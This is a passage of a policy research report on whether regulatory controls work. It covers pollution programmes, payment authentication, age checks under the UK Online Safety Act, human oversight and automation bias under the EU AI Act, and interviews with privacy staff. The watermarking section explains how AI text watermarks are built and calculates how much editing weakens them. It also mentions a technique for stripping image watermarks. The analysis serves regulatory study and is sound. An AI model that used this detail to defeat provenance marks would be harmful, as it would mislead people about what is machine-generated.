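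### Whether regulators could check the reports

All of these studies rely on factories' own reports of their releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) examined how 7,157 factories responded to different kinds of state programme from 1988 to 2003. The programmes overlap with Bennear's planning laws but are broader, and none set a legal limit on a factory's releases. Some offered free technical advice, training or grants, while others charged factories a fee for filing their release reports or penalised them for not reporting.

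After a state adopted a programme, releases at the average factory fell by about 12% compared with factories in states that had none at the time. The estimated reduction was about 24% in states that adopted before 1990 and about 5% in states that adopted later, though the later figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bui thinks factories in the later states had already learned from those in the earlier states. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, support this explanation. They estimated an overall reduction of 11–15% and found that know-how spread mainly within industries rather than between neighbouring states. If know-how did spread this way, the comparison factories also benefited, and the true effect is larger than the estimate.

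The 24% figure is less reliable than it looks, because only about 8% of the observations in the sample come from before a state adopted its programme. The data begin in 1988, so states that adopted a programme before 1990 have at most one year of earlier releases for comparison.

Bui tested the method by pretending that the later states had adopted their programmes in 1987. The false date had no significant effect, as expected if the method is sound. But the true dates had no significant effect in those states either, so the test is only mildly reassuring.

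The most useful finding for AI regulation is that penalties for not reporting lowered reported releases only of chemicals that regulators could monitor fairly easily, mainly air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The penalties had no effect on most chemicals. More strangely, filing fees raised reported releases in early-adopting states. Bui suggests that factories expecting more scrutiny preferred to report too much rather than too little. The fees may therefore have raised reported releases without changing actual pollution.

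Results may also have differed between chemicals because the easily monitored ones mostly came under technology standards as well, so factories may have been installing equipment for them anyway. Bui and Kapon tried to separate the two kinds of regulation and still found that factories responded to fees and penalties only where regulators could easily monitor the chemical. Technical assistance, by contrast, reduced releases only of chemicals that no conventional rule covered.

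Coglianese and Lazer recommend process mandates where results are hard to monitor, but the threat of penalties had the least effect there. Advice still worked, presumably because some factories were willing to improve but didn't know how. An AI regulator that can't test systems might similarly achieve more by giving small companies good testing tools than by fining them for late paperwork. But advice won't do much about a company that already knows its product is harmful and profits from it.

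Bui also found that in the early-adopting states, training had a large effect at first that then wore off, while technical assistance became more effective over time for chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act. The effect of training may have faded because factories had cleaned up partly to head off stricter rules, and relaxed when few such rules came. Bui leaves open whether the improvements were permanent. AI companies that adopt safeguards while legislators are debating a law might relax in the same way if the law never passes.

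### Conventional rules and voluntary systems

Rules that limit pollution directly have sometimes had much larger effects. In 1998 the EPA issued the Cluster Rule, which restricted air and water pollution from paper mills. Gray and Shadbegian studied about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009 and found that chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the 99% the agency had predicted. Toxic air pollutants fell by less than predicted, and not always significantly. Much of the drop in chloroform came before the rule took effect, so mills may have prepared early or had other reasons to change. The study also tracked mills over time without comparing them to similar mills that the rule didn't cover.

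People can also credit a reporting duty with gains that came from conventional rules. Bui's earlier *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* looked at oil refineries and concluded that people had overestimated the effect of compulsory toxic release reports and underestimated the benefits of direct limits on ordinary pollutants. Something similar could easily happen with AI. If a company must both publish a risk assessment and block certain outputs, a drop in harmful outputs is weak evidence that the assessment helped.

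Results for management systems outside the planning laws are mixed. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it. Managers at those factories reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than managers at factories without a system, but no significant difference in other areas. In another case, about 300 metal finishing firms that joined a voluntary EPA programme showed lower pollution than in 1992, but many of the reductions had happened before the programme started in 1998.

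Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise doubted that management systems alone would lead companies to make large investments. They thought the biggest improvements would need mandatory technologies or strict performance standards. Some also pointed out that small gains spread across a factory might not show up in a study that measures only one kind of pollution.

Coglianese and Nash's later, wider review, *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), covers the internal systems that companies use to list their legal duties, assign responsibility for them, track progress and correct failures, in fields from finance to aviation. Companies with certain types of system had fewer violations and managed risk better, but the effects were "rather modest". Managers' attitudes and company culture also mattered, and a checklist doesn't supply them. This is a problem for a law that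 requires every company to adopt a system, because companies that adopt one voluntarily probably have the right attitudes already. The quality management system that the AI Act requires closely resembles these systems, so a modest improvement is a reasonable guess for its effect too.

Some studies in this field measure only the process. *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) found that American chemical plants audited themselves more often when they had a cooperative relationship with their regulator. The paper cites other research linking audits to better compliance with pollution limits, but its own result concerns the number of audits.

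### Authentication and payment fraud

European payments provide some of the best data on technical control mandates. EU law has required "strong customer authentication" since September 2019, although supervisors gave firms until the end of 2020 to comply for online card payments. When someone pays online, the bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone), or is (such as a fingerprint). Without both checks, the payment shouldn't go through unless an exemption applies.

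The law requires the extra check by default, but one of the exemptions works as a performance standard. A payment provider may skip the check on low-risk card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate for such payments is no higher than 0.13%. For payments of up to €500, the limit is 0.01%.

Fraud fell as the requirement took effect. The European Central Bank (ECB) reported that in 2021, the first full year after the extended deadline, fraud made up 0.028% of the value of card payments, the lowest share since its records began. The European Banking Authority and the ECB jointly reported in August 2024 that authenticated payments had lower fraud rates than other payments, especially for cards. The fraud rate on card payments was about ten times as high when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply.

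Authentication alone doesn't explain the tenfold gap, because payments to distant sellers were riskier before the rule too. The comparison between authenticated and other payments is also imperfect. Banks exempt payments that look safe, which makes the unauthenticated group look better, but that group also includes telephone orders and other payments that are hard to protect. Still, the timing, geography and type of payment are all consistent with an effect of authentication, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three.

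Criminals have adapted to authentication. The European Banking Authority warned in April 2024 that they were increasingly tricking customers into making or approving payments themselves. Authentication confirms that the real customer is paying, so it does not protect customers who have been deceived. Critics of fixed rules expect this kind of narrow compliance, but the fraud that the control was meant to stop did fall.

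Several features of payments helped the rule to work, and AI regulation has few of them. Fraud losses are easy to count, and customers usually notice them and complain. Providers must report their fraud figures to the authorities. A bank that fails to apply the check generally bears the loss, so it has a reason to make the check work even without inspections. The result applies best to AI systems that act for a user, such as an agent that shops or moves money. A required confirmation before each payment could be tested in the same way, with the same fraud statistics. The result applies poorly to harms such as biased ranking of applicants, because a rejected applicant gets no statement showing a loss.

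### Encryption and lost patient data

Regulators often ask for encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. The Polish authority did so after a probation officer lost a USB stick. But *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), a study of American hospitals by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, found no decrease in publicised data losses associated with the use of encryption. Losses through internal fraud and missing computer equipment increased.

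Part of the explanation is that encryption doesn't stop insiders, such as a dishonest employee with a password, from reading records. Miller and Tucker also stress that encryption needs careful data management to succeed, and a hospital that trusts the software may become less careful about who has access and where staff take their laptops.

The result is more surprising because many American states exempt encrypted data from their breach-notification rules, so encryption should have lowered the number of publicised losses even if hospitals lost just as many computers. But hospitals chose whether to encrypt, and those with the most to lose or the best records of missing equipment may have been the most likely to do so. Counting publicised losses also puts a stolen laptop with unreadable files in much the same category as one with readable files, although the first does patients far less harm.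 The study is good evidence that installing encryption doesn't reliably prevent incidents, but weaker evidence that it makes patients worse off.

AI controls should match the threats they address. A developer could encrypt a valuable model against outside thieves and still lose it to an employee with legitimate access. Against that risk, encryption and organisational rules about access depend on each other, so a law that required only encryption would not ensure that the access rules were adequate.

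### Two kinds of duty in the UK Online Safety Act

Comparing payments with factories mixes up the type of rule with the industry. The UK's Online Safety Act avoids some of this problem because it imposes both types of duty on the same services. The regulator, Ofcom, phased them in during 2025:

| Date | Duty on services within its scope | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Finish an assessment of the risks from illegal content | Process |
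| 17 March | Take proportionate measures against illegal content | Result without a number, with mechanisms suggested in Ofcom's codes |
| 24 July | Finish an assessment of the risks to children | Process |
| 25 July | Use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from pornography and certain other harmful content | Mechanism, with a result it must achieve |

Each assessment deadline came a day before a duty to act, so the dates don't perfectly separate the effects of the two types of requirement. A change in late March could be due to the assessment or to the measures.

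The March deadline produced few changes that an ordinary user would notice. Some small forums closed or blocked British visitors, saying they couldn't manage the legal burden. This changed deployed behaviour but didn't make the forums safer. Some file-sharing services began to check uploads against databases of known child abuse images, but they did so after Ofcom had opened enforcement cases, and Ofcom's codes specifically recommend these checks. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond to its requests for information, including a request for its risk assessment. The fine didn't establish whether anything on the site had become safer.

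The July date had far more visible effects. Pornhub, Reddit, X, Discord and other services began checking British users' ages, typically by asking for an identity document or estimating age from a photo of their face. Anyone could confirm this by opening one of these sites in Britain and then through a connection abroad. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that Pornhub's daily British visits fell by 47% between 24 July and 8 August.

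Many users got around the checks. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a British user appear to be in another country, where the site doesn't require proof of age. Proton VPN reported that its hourly sign-ups from the UK rose by more than 1,400% when the duty began. According to Ofcom, daily use of VPN apps roughly doubled, then declined but stayed above its earlier level. Some users got past Discord's facial check with pictures of a video game character. Some smaller pornography sites without checks gained visitors.

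The 47% drop overstates how many people stopped visiting, because Similarweb would count a British user with a VPN as a visitor from another country. The drop also includes both adults who didn't want to identify themselves and the children the law was meant to protect. To measure the law's benefit, researchers would have to compare how often children see pornography, including on sites without checks, in Britain and in a country with no such law.

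Even so, the comparison favours the mechanism on the narrow question of whether services changed. Outsiders could see within minutes which sites had complied, and Ofcom acted much faster than the data protection authorities did over Meta and TikTok. In December 2025, less than five months after the July date, it fined AVS Group £1 million for not having effective age checks on its pornography sites. The risk assessments may have led to less visible improvements, such as better moderation or safer recommendations, but outsiders would struggle to link these to documents they can't read.

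Age checks on AI chatbots would probably follow the same pattern. Researchers could quickly confirm that a chatbot had one, and some teenagers would switch to a VPN or to a model that runs on their own computer. The presence of an age check wouldn't show whether the chatbot treated the remaining users safely.

### Finding outcomes to count for AI

The factory studies were possible because every plant reported the same chemicals in the same units every year, whereas AI systems have no common unit of harm. Even for pollution, *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, an article on the EPA's rules for toxic air pollutants, cites a shortage of data and the difficulty of working out what would have happened without a rule as significant barriers to evaluating rules afterward.

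Rules meant to prevent catastrophes are even harder to assess. TRB's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, the full report that the National Academies scheme comes from, notes that this difficulty is inherent because there are so few catastrophes. If a serious AI accident happens once in ten years, two years without one under a new law are almost no evidence that the law works. Regulators of pipelines and chemical plants can track near misses instead, and AI regulators could do the same, for instance by counting cases in which a monitor stopped an agent before it did damage.

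But a count of reported incidents could mislead in the same way the filing fees did. If a new law makes companies report AI incidents and the number of reports doubles, companies may only have become more careful about reporting. Researchers would need incidents they could verify independently, or a standard set of tests they ran themselves on products the law covers and products it doesn't.

The AI Act will allow some such comparisons. From December 2027, a company that sells hiring software in both Europe and the United States will have to meet the high-risk duties only for the European version. Researchers with access to both versions could submit the same invented applications and compare the rankings, explanations and logs. If the company sells one version everywhere, the comparison will show no effect even if the law improved the software. Researchers could at least find out whether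 the software changed by also testing it before the deadline, which would mean starting in 2027.

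## Experiments on the controls that AI laws require

Comparisons between regulated and unregulated AI products will take years, but researchers can already test the controls that laws require. A company that installs an ineffective control can comply with the law and change very little. There is a fair amount of research on two controls that the AI Act requires, human oversight of high-risk systems and marks that identify AI-generated content.

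### Automation bias and how to measure it

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, mentions this bias by name but sets no minimum share of a system's mistakes that its human overseers must catch.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a strict way to measure the bias. Each participant judges a case alone, then sees the system's answer and may revise the judgement. Researchers count the cases in which a participant abandoned a correct judgement for the system's wrong answer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, used a looser measure, how often participants agreed with the AI, which also counts people who agreed because the AI was right.

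### How often reviewers follow bad advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, received advice from a decision-support system and could then change their answer. Members of the general public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so 3.9% of the time. The gap is statistically significant, although the cadets' figure comes from only 20 cases. Training may explain the gap, or West Point may admit people who are harder to sway. The experiment couldn't detect the opposite error, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it.

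In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

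*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of hospital patients to diagnose and treat. They were right 66% of the time without AI and 56% when the AI gave them a wrong prediction. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Hiring software would probably discourage corrections in the same way if recruiters could accept a suggested rejection with one click but had to write a reason for overruling it. The recruiters would still have the power to override that Article 14 requires.

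People in experiments may have less reason to be careful than people at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Experts are probably more careful with their real work, but they can also be under time pressure there, like a recruiter with 300 applications to clear in an afternoon.

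An employer may not see the problem in its own records. Suppose hiring software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A recruiter who approves all of them is right 950 times. A conscientious colleague who catches 25 of the mistakes but overrules 30 good recommendations is right 945 times, so the recruiter who checked nothing has slightly higher overall accuracy.

### Oversight as cover for a flawed system

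In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He argued that oversight rules can do harm because the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved the output.

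*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which Green and Yiling Chen gave participants pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened. Reviewers meant to correct an algorithm's bias may therefore add to it.

Green would require agencies to produce evidence, before they use an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works. That is a much better test than asking whether an override exists. But his argument isn't a reason to remove the override, because clinicians who saw a wrong prediction still got more than half their cases right.

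### Designs that help people catch mistakes

One remedy is selective prediction, in which the system withholds advice that is likely to be wrong. This raised the 259 clinicians' accuracy from 56% to 64%, almost as high as without AI. However, when they learned that the system had abstained, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than without AI. They may have taken the abstention to mean that nothing was wrong.

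*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people judge answers from an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. Showing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but none of the methods helped overall. In a second study, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people stop and think, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. Explanations can help with the narrower aim of fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* reports that explaining fairness made parole decisions fairer.

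A regulator could require any of these designs, but each has a drawback. Customers would probably ask providers to switch off a step that slows their staff down, and the wording of Article 14 is flexible enough to allow this.

### Labels, metadata and watermarks

Content marking depends less on people paying attention. Besides metadata and watermarks, a company can use a visible label, such as a logo in the corner of a picture. People can see the label without software, but anyone can crop it out. Some companies also compute a code, called a fingerprint, from each output and keep it to compare later with a suspicious file.

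Plain text loses its metadata when someone copies it, so only a watermark can travel with it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, describe the usual method:

1. The system writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before choosing each one, it combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a random-looking number.
2. That number gives every candidate token a score between 0 and 1, and the system slightly favours tokens with high scores.
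3. A detector that has the key recalculates the scores. They average 1/2 in ordinary text and 1/2 + ε in marked text, where ε is a small bias.

If only one token can sensibly come next, the system has no choice to influence and ε is zero. Short or very predictable text is therefore hard to mark. In a trial on about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, the watermark caused no significant drop in users' ratings.

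### The duties in Europe and China

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make synthetic audio, images, video and text detectable through a machine-readable mark. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The provider's method must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. The Act therefore requires both a technical mechanism and a result, but sets no numerical threshold for the result.

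These duties began on 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), nobody has to mark images, audio or video generated before August.

The European Commission's code of practice asks for two layers of marking on images but accepts a watermark alone for plain text longer than 200 tokens. Companies that sign must also offer a detection tool, generally free of charge. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney, xAI and Stability AI aren't on the list, but the Act still binds them if they offer image generators in the EU. Delbianco and colleagues note that signing gives no presumption of conformity. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods, though, and may face more questions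 from authorities.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) objects that Article 50 requires no shared test, no independent audit and no detector outside the vendor's control, so marking could become a "compliance ritual". *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) similarly argues that without standards for outputs, providers have no clear way to comply. The tests in the code only partly address these objections, because the companies run them themselves.

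China's rules came earlier and are more detailed. The country's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and come with a mandatory national standard that sets, for example, the size of the visible text on a picture.

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Required on synthetic content; the provider chooses the method | Required in the file's metadata, with details such as the provider's name or code; watermarks encouraged |
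| Visible label | Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some published text | Providers must label content that could mislead the public, but may supply an unlabelled copy to a user who accepts responsibility |
| Social media platforms | The code encourages them to preserve metadata | They must check metadata and label posts as AI-generated, or as possibly or suspectedly so |

The Chinese rules are closer to a pure technical control mandate, and an inspector could check most of them by measuring the label and reading the file's metadata. They also place a duty on platforms, where marks most often disappear. But *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends testing how many posts carry a label, whether viewers understand it and whether people can appeal a wrong one, and a law that specifies the label's size doesn't guarantee any of these.

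### How many image generators mark their output

For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators before the European duties began. They made at least two images with each, inspected the files and read the companies' documentation.

| Type of generator | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
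| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App connects to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on the Hugging Face platform | 10 | 2 |
| Company offers others' models under its own brand | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 |

Of the 19 generators that marked images, 12 used metadata and eight used a watermark, including one that used both. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Only nine of the 50 generators added a visible label, and five of those let users remove it, sometimes for a fee.

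Most companies with their own models marked images before any European law required it. They have private reasons to, because training a model on AI-generated images can make it worse. Marking was mostly missing further down the supply chain. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs offer a watermarking tool with their open models, yet Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't find the watermark in many of the apps built on those models. Article 50 makes the app's provider responsible. Only 3 of the 40 providers whose location the researchers checked were in the EU, and European authorities may struggle to reach small foreign ones.

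No comparable count seems to have been published since the duties began, so it isn't known whether they raised the 38%. The nearest evidence is on detectors. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found in August 2026 that seven of the providers it examined seemed to have no public detector. Of the public detectors, only one company's recognised every test image from its own generator. Some of the seven providers may have been within the law in Europe at the time, because older systems had until December to comply.

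### What editing and reposting do to a mark

For text, Delbianco and colleagues calculate how quickly editing weakens a watermark. Suppose an editor replaces a share δ of the tokens at random, and each score depends on its own token and the *h* tokens before it. A score survives only if none of those *h* + 1 tokens has changed, which has probability (1 − δ)<sup>*h*+1</sup>.

Google's text watermark generally scores each token using that token and the four before it. Replacing 10% of the tokens therefore leaves 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, of the scores intact. The detector has no way to separate the intact scores from the rest, so the average bias shrinks to 59% of its original size. Detecting the watermark with the same confidence then requires 1/0.59², or about 2.9, times as much text. Replacing 20% of the tokens raises this to about nine times as much.

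This matters for the code's threshold of 200 tokens, or very roughly 150 English words. In Delbianco and colleagues' simulation, after ordinary editing, text of about that length could be too short for a firm conclusion. They propose that detectors report one of three results: watermark supported, not supported or inconclusive. Even "not supported" wouldn't show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model could have generated it.

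Uploading an image can be enough to remove its metadata. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with signed metadata to eight platforms, and only one told viewers that it wasn't real. Watermarks can survive an upload that removes metadata, but *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* cites MarkNull, a 2026 technique that removes watermarks from AI-generated images.

### Why marks are easier to police than oversight

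The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for breaching the marking and oversight duties. For most companies, it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If authorities enforce marking more than oversight, the maximum fine won't explain the difference.

Automatic checking explains part of the difference. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their inspection tool, so anyone can run it on new images, and generating 1,000 images costs little. To test human reviewers, an inspector could plant known mistakes among their cases, as airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray screening. But if a recruiter catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, and the result applies only to that recruiter with that workload.

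The law also splits responsibility for oversight awkwardly. Article 14 mainly regulates the design of the product, but whether a recruiter catches mistakes depends heavily on the employer, which decides how many cases each person reviews and how much time they get. A provider could build a good interface that reviewers never have time to use. Holding the provider responsible makes more sense for a watermark, which works the same for every customer.

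But a software control can still be hard to check. An outsider can't find a well-hidden watermark without the key or a detector. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that Meta had not shared the model needed to detect its watermark, and the European code lets companies restrict access to text detectors while these remain unreliable. For an ordinary researcher, such a watermark is as hard to inspect as a recruiter's attention. Marks are enforceable partly because the rules also require detectors, so they will be harder to enforce if those detectors work badly.

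An authority can easily prove that a mark is missing. If the mark is present but weak, the authority has to argue about whether it is "robust" enough, which is much the same as arguing about whether a system's oversight is "effective". Standards could supply numbers for both. For oversight, a standard could require the provider to run some of its tests before sale with real reviewers and planted mistakes, and to report how many of the mistakes the reviewers caught.

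## Interviews with the people who carry out compliance

Before an engineer adds a watermark or an override button, someone in the company has to decide that the law requires one and tell the engineer. Crawls and audits can show that a product didn't change, but seldom which of these steps failed. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing the people involved. Most of these interviews are about privacy law, which has occupied compliance staff for much longer than AI law has.

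### Privacy officers with room to decide

*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) reports on more than 60 interviews in North America and Europe between 2008 and 2012. Bamberger and Mulligan mainly interviewed chief privacy officers whom academics, lawyers, regulators and campaigners had named as leaders in the field. The first interviews lasted 90 to 135 minutes. They also read internal documents and talked to managers and engineers at the officers' companies. Intel and Nokia were among the project's funders.

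The American officers said that statutes set only a minimum and gave little guidance on new products. Senior managers couldn't tell from such vague law what a good privacy programme looked like, so they deferred to the officer. One officer's bosses asked for a "wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to explain what that meant.

The officers used this freedom to make privacy part of the company's ordinary management. A privacy problem could appear in the same tracking system as a production fault and reach the board through the same audits. Trained employees in each business unit were supposed to raise privacy issues while a product was still in development, and the unit's executives were accountable for the results.

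Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the officers' influence not only to vague law but also to state laws that make companies disclose data breaches, pressure from campaigners and the press, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which had become an activist privacy regulator. Officers could cite any of these when arguing for a safer design.

The project grew to almost 100 interviews in five countries. Mulligan and Bamberger report in *The Modern Privacy Function* that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, despite very different laws. According to their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), these two countries had more ambiguous rules and the strongest privacy management. Companies in France and Spain, which were more rule-bound, concentrated on compliance procedures.

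The comparison of five countries favours broad duties over detailed procedural ones, but the evidence is thin. The countries differ in many ways besides the wording of their laws. The comparison also ranks management practices rather than products, and a company with a powerful privacy officer can still release an app that collects too much data.

### Engineers who seldom saw the privacy team

For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) put similar questions to the people who build products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 current and former technologists. The article uses the interviews with those who had experience at high-tech companies, from start-ups to Google and Facebook. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms. About a third of his interviewees were recommended by other interviewees, and he approached some of the others at technology conferences.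 All but one wanted some degree of anonymity.

Many of the engineers thought privacy meant telling users what would happen to their data. Nine explicitly equated it with encryption. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Several had never met anyone from the privacy staff, and many didn't know of any checklist or assessment they were supposed to use. One said such a policy "would have been great" and could have helped the company avoid some problems.

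Google created a privacy team in 2010, after several privacy failures, and its members were supposed to work inside design teams. Former employees said the team worked more like a checkpoint at the end of the process, mostly asking whether anyone could hack the product. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." The same person said the privacy staff hadn't stopped the engineers from doing their work, so the review seems to have changed little, at least for that person's products.

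Lawyers had little contact with engineers either. Several in-house lawyers said they were happy to help but waited for design teams to come to them. Engineers with no privacy training often couldn't tell that they had a problem. Both sides could therefore do their jobs as they understood them and never discuss it.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, explains how a legal duty can narrow as a company puts it into practice, much as Edelman described in employment law. Compliance staff have to interpret the vague parts of the law. Some of them present the law as a way to protect the company from fines and lawsuits, although it is meant to address risks to users. They then turn this interpretation into checklists and templates, which spread through conferences and software vendors. Waldman accepts that such tools can be useful and that many companies take them seriously. But an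 engineer who receives only the checklist cannot tell what it leaves out.

Outside checks can weaken in the same way. A 2011 settlement with the FTC required Google to run a privacy programme and have an independent assessor review it every two years. Waldman read a redacted copy of the first assessment. It concluded, in words taken from the FTC's order, that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and it cited Google's answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. The redactions may hide some independent testing, but if they don't, the FTC mostly received Google's own account of its programme, signed by the assessor.

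### How both accounts can be true

Waldman argues that the privacy officers' policies hadn't fully reached the people writing the code, though he doesn't dispute what the officers said. An officer can truthfully describe a policy of placing privacy staff in design teams even if an engineer at the same company has never met one. Staff turnover was high, and many engineers worked only with other engineers. One lawyer told Waldman that he spent most of his time with the chief privacy officer and the general counsel, and that nobody wanted him talking to an engineer.

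The samples differ too. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for companies that others in the field regarded as models, while Waldman included start-ups and people who had left their jobs. Engineers also don't see everything privacy staff do. If an officer persuades executives to drop a feature before anyone starts building it, the engineers may never hear about it.

The more serious disagreement is about the effects of vague law. In both accounts, it lets a company's own experts decide what compliance means. Bamberger and Mulligan found officers using that power to ask for more than the law required, while Waldman found that many companies settled for whatever would protect them from penalties. He told the blog TeachPrivacy that privacy professionals work within corporate structures that co-opt them, and he doesn't attribute the companies' behavior to bad motives.

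Outside pressure probably explains part of the difference. Many of the engineers in Waldman's study who took privacy seriously worked at companies that had faced strong regulatory action. Elsewhere, lawyers and executives cited the low risk of an FTC case as a reason not to push engineers to change a design. The agency averaged only about ten privacy cases a year.

Google's case complicates this explanation, because its former engineers still described box-ticking after the FTC had acted against the company. However, the settlement mainly required more process, in the form of a privacy programme and regular assessments. An order to change a particular product might have affected the engineers' work more directly. One company's experience can't settle that, but it suggests that what a regulator demands matters as well as whether it acts.

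### Choosing a "technical measure"

The GDPR mostly leaves companies to choose their own "technical and organisational measures". For *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures* (2022), Klymenko, Elahidoost and colleagues asked 16 lawyers, engineers and other privacy professionals what they understood by "technical measures". The researchers found the interviewees through personal contacts, earlier contact lists, LinkedIn searches and referrals, and sent them the questions in advance.

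The answers had little in common. One lawyer defined technical measures as methods and processes for reducing risk "from an organizational corporate standpoint", a definition broad enough to include a training course. Others mentioned hardware and software, encryption, or keeping track of where data goes. Surprisingly, the lawyers were more likely than the engineers to name specific technologies, including some that appear in the text of the GDPR. The engineers talked more about how vague the duty was.

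This vagueness can discourage companies from using stronger technology. A privacy architect at a large German software company mentioned homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. The architect doubted whether a company could "claim to have any benefit" from such techniques when demonstrating compliance. Another engineer said senior management decided whether to adopt them. If a regulator won't clearly give credit for a better control, a manager has less reason to pay for it.

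Engineers might be more likely to build a mechanism into a product if the law names it. The engineers Waldman interviewed knew little about their companies' privacy policies, but they knew they had to prevent hacking. Security has a fairly clear technical meaning, and breaches are expensive. But many of them treated security as all there was to privacy, even though a company can encrypt data that it should never have collected. Engineers might similarly treat a required watermark as all they need to do about deceptive images.

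Klymenko and colleagues also found that engineers mostly took direction from their own managers, who put questions to the legal team. Ordinary engineers seldom dealt directly with lawyers other than the data protection officer, who oversees a company's compliance with the GDPR. One privacy engineer took legal questions first to senior colleagues who used to be lawyers.

Many interviewees wanted more contact between the two professions. A privacy engineer disagreed, saying that lawyers were "not going to know how to do what I do." But companies can't rely on privacy engineers alone to close the gap. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 of them in the United States and found that their responsibilities, required skills and place in the organisation varied widely. A law requiring companies to employ a privacy engineer would therefore do little to ensure that this person could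 change a design.

### Why interviews can mislead

People tend to describe their own work as important. A privacy officer who says that privacy shapes every product is protecting both their own reputation and their employer's. New York's hiring-tool auditors had a similar interest in the problems they described. Engineers may be tempted to understate the influence of compliance staff, since "nobody told me" is a comfortable explanation for a bad design. People who have left a company may hold a grudge against it.

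Companies that agree to take part may also be unusual, since a company that ignores privacy law has little reason to let researchers in. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose leaders and say their results weren't meant to represent companies in general. By Waldman's count, their work describes how nine leading privacy professionals filled the gaps in the law.

Waldman approached individuals, so he depended less on companies' permission. But people often recommend others like themselves, and he says his findings can't describe all engineers or lawyers. While the article was still in progress, he told the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that he hypothesized engineers needed to "buy in" (*Digging Deeper into Privacy on the Ground*). His interviews rarely followed a set script, which leaves more room for an interviewer's expectations to influence the conversation.

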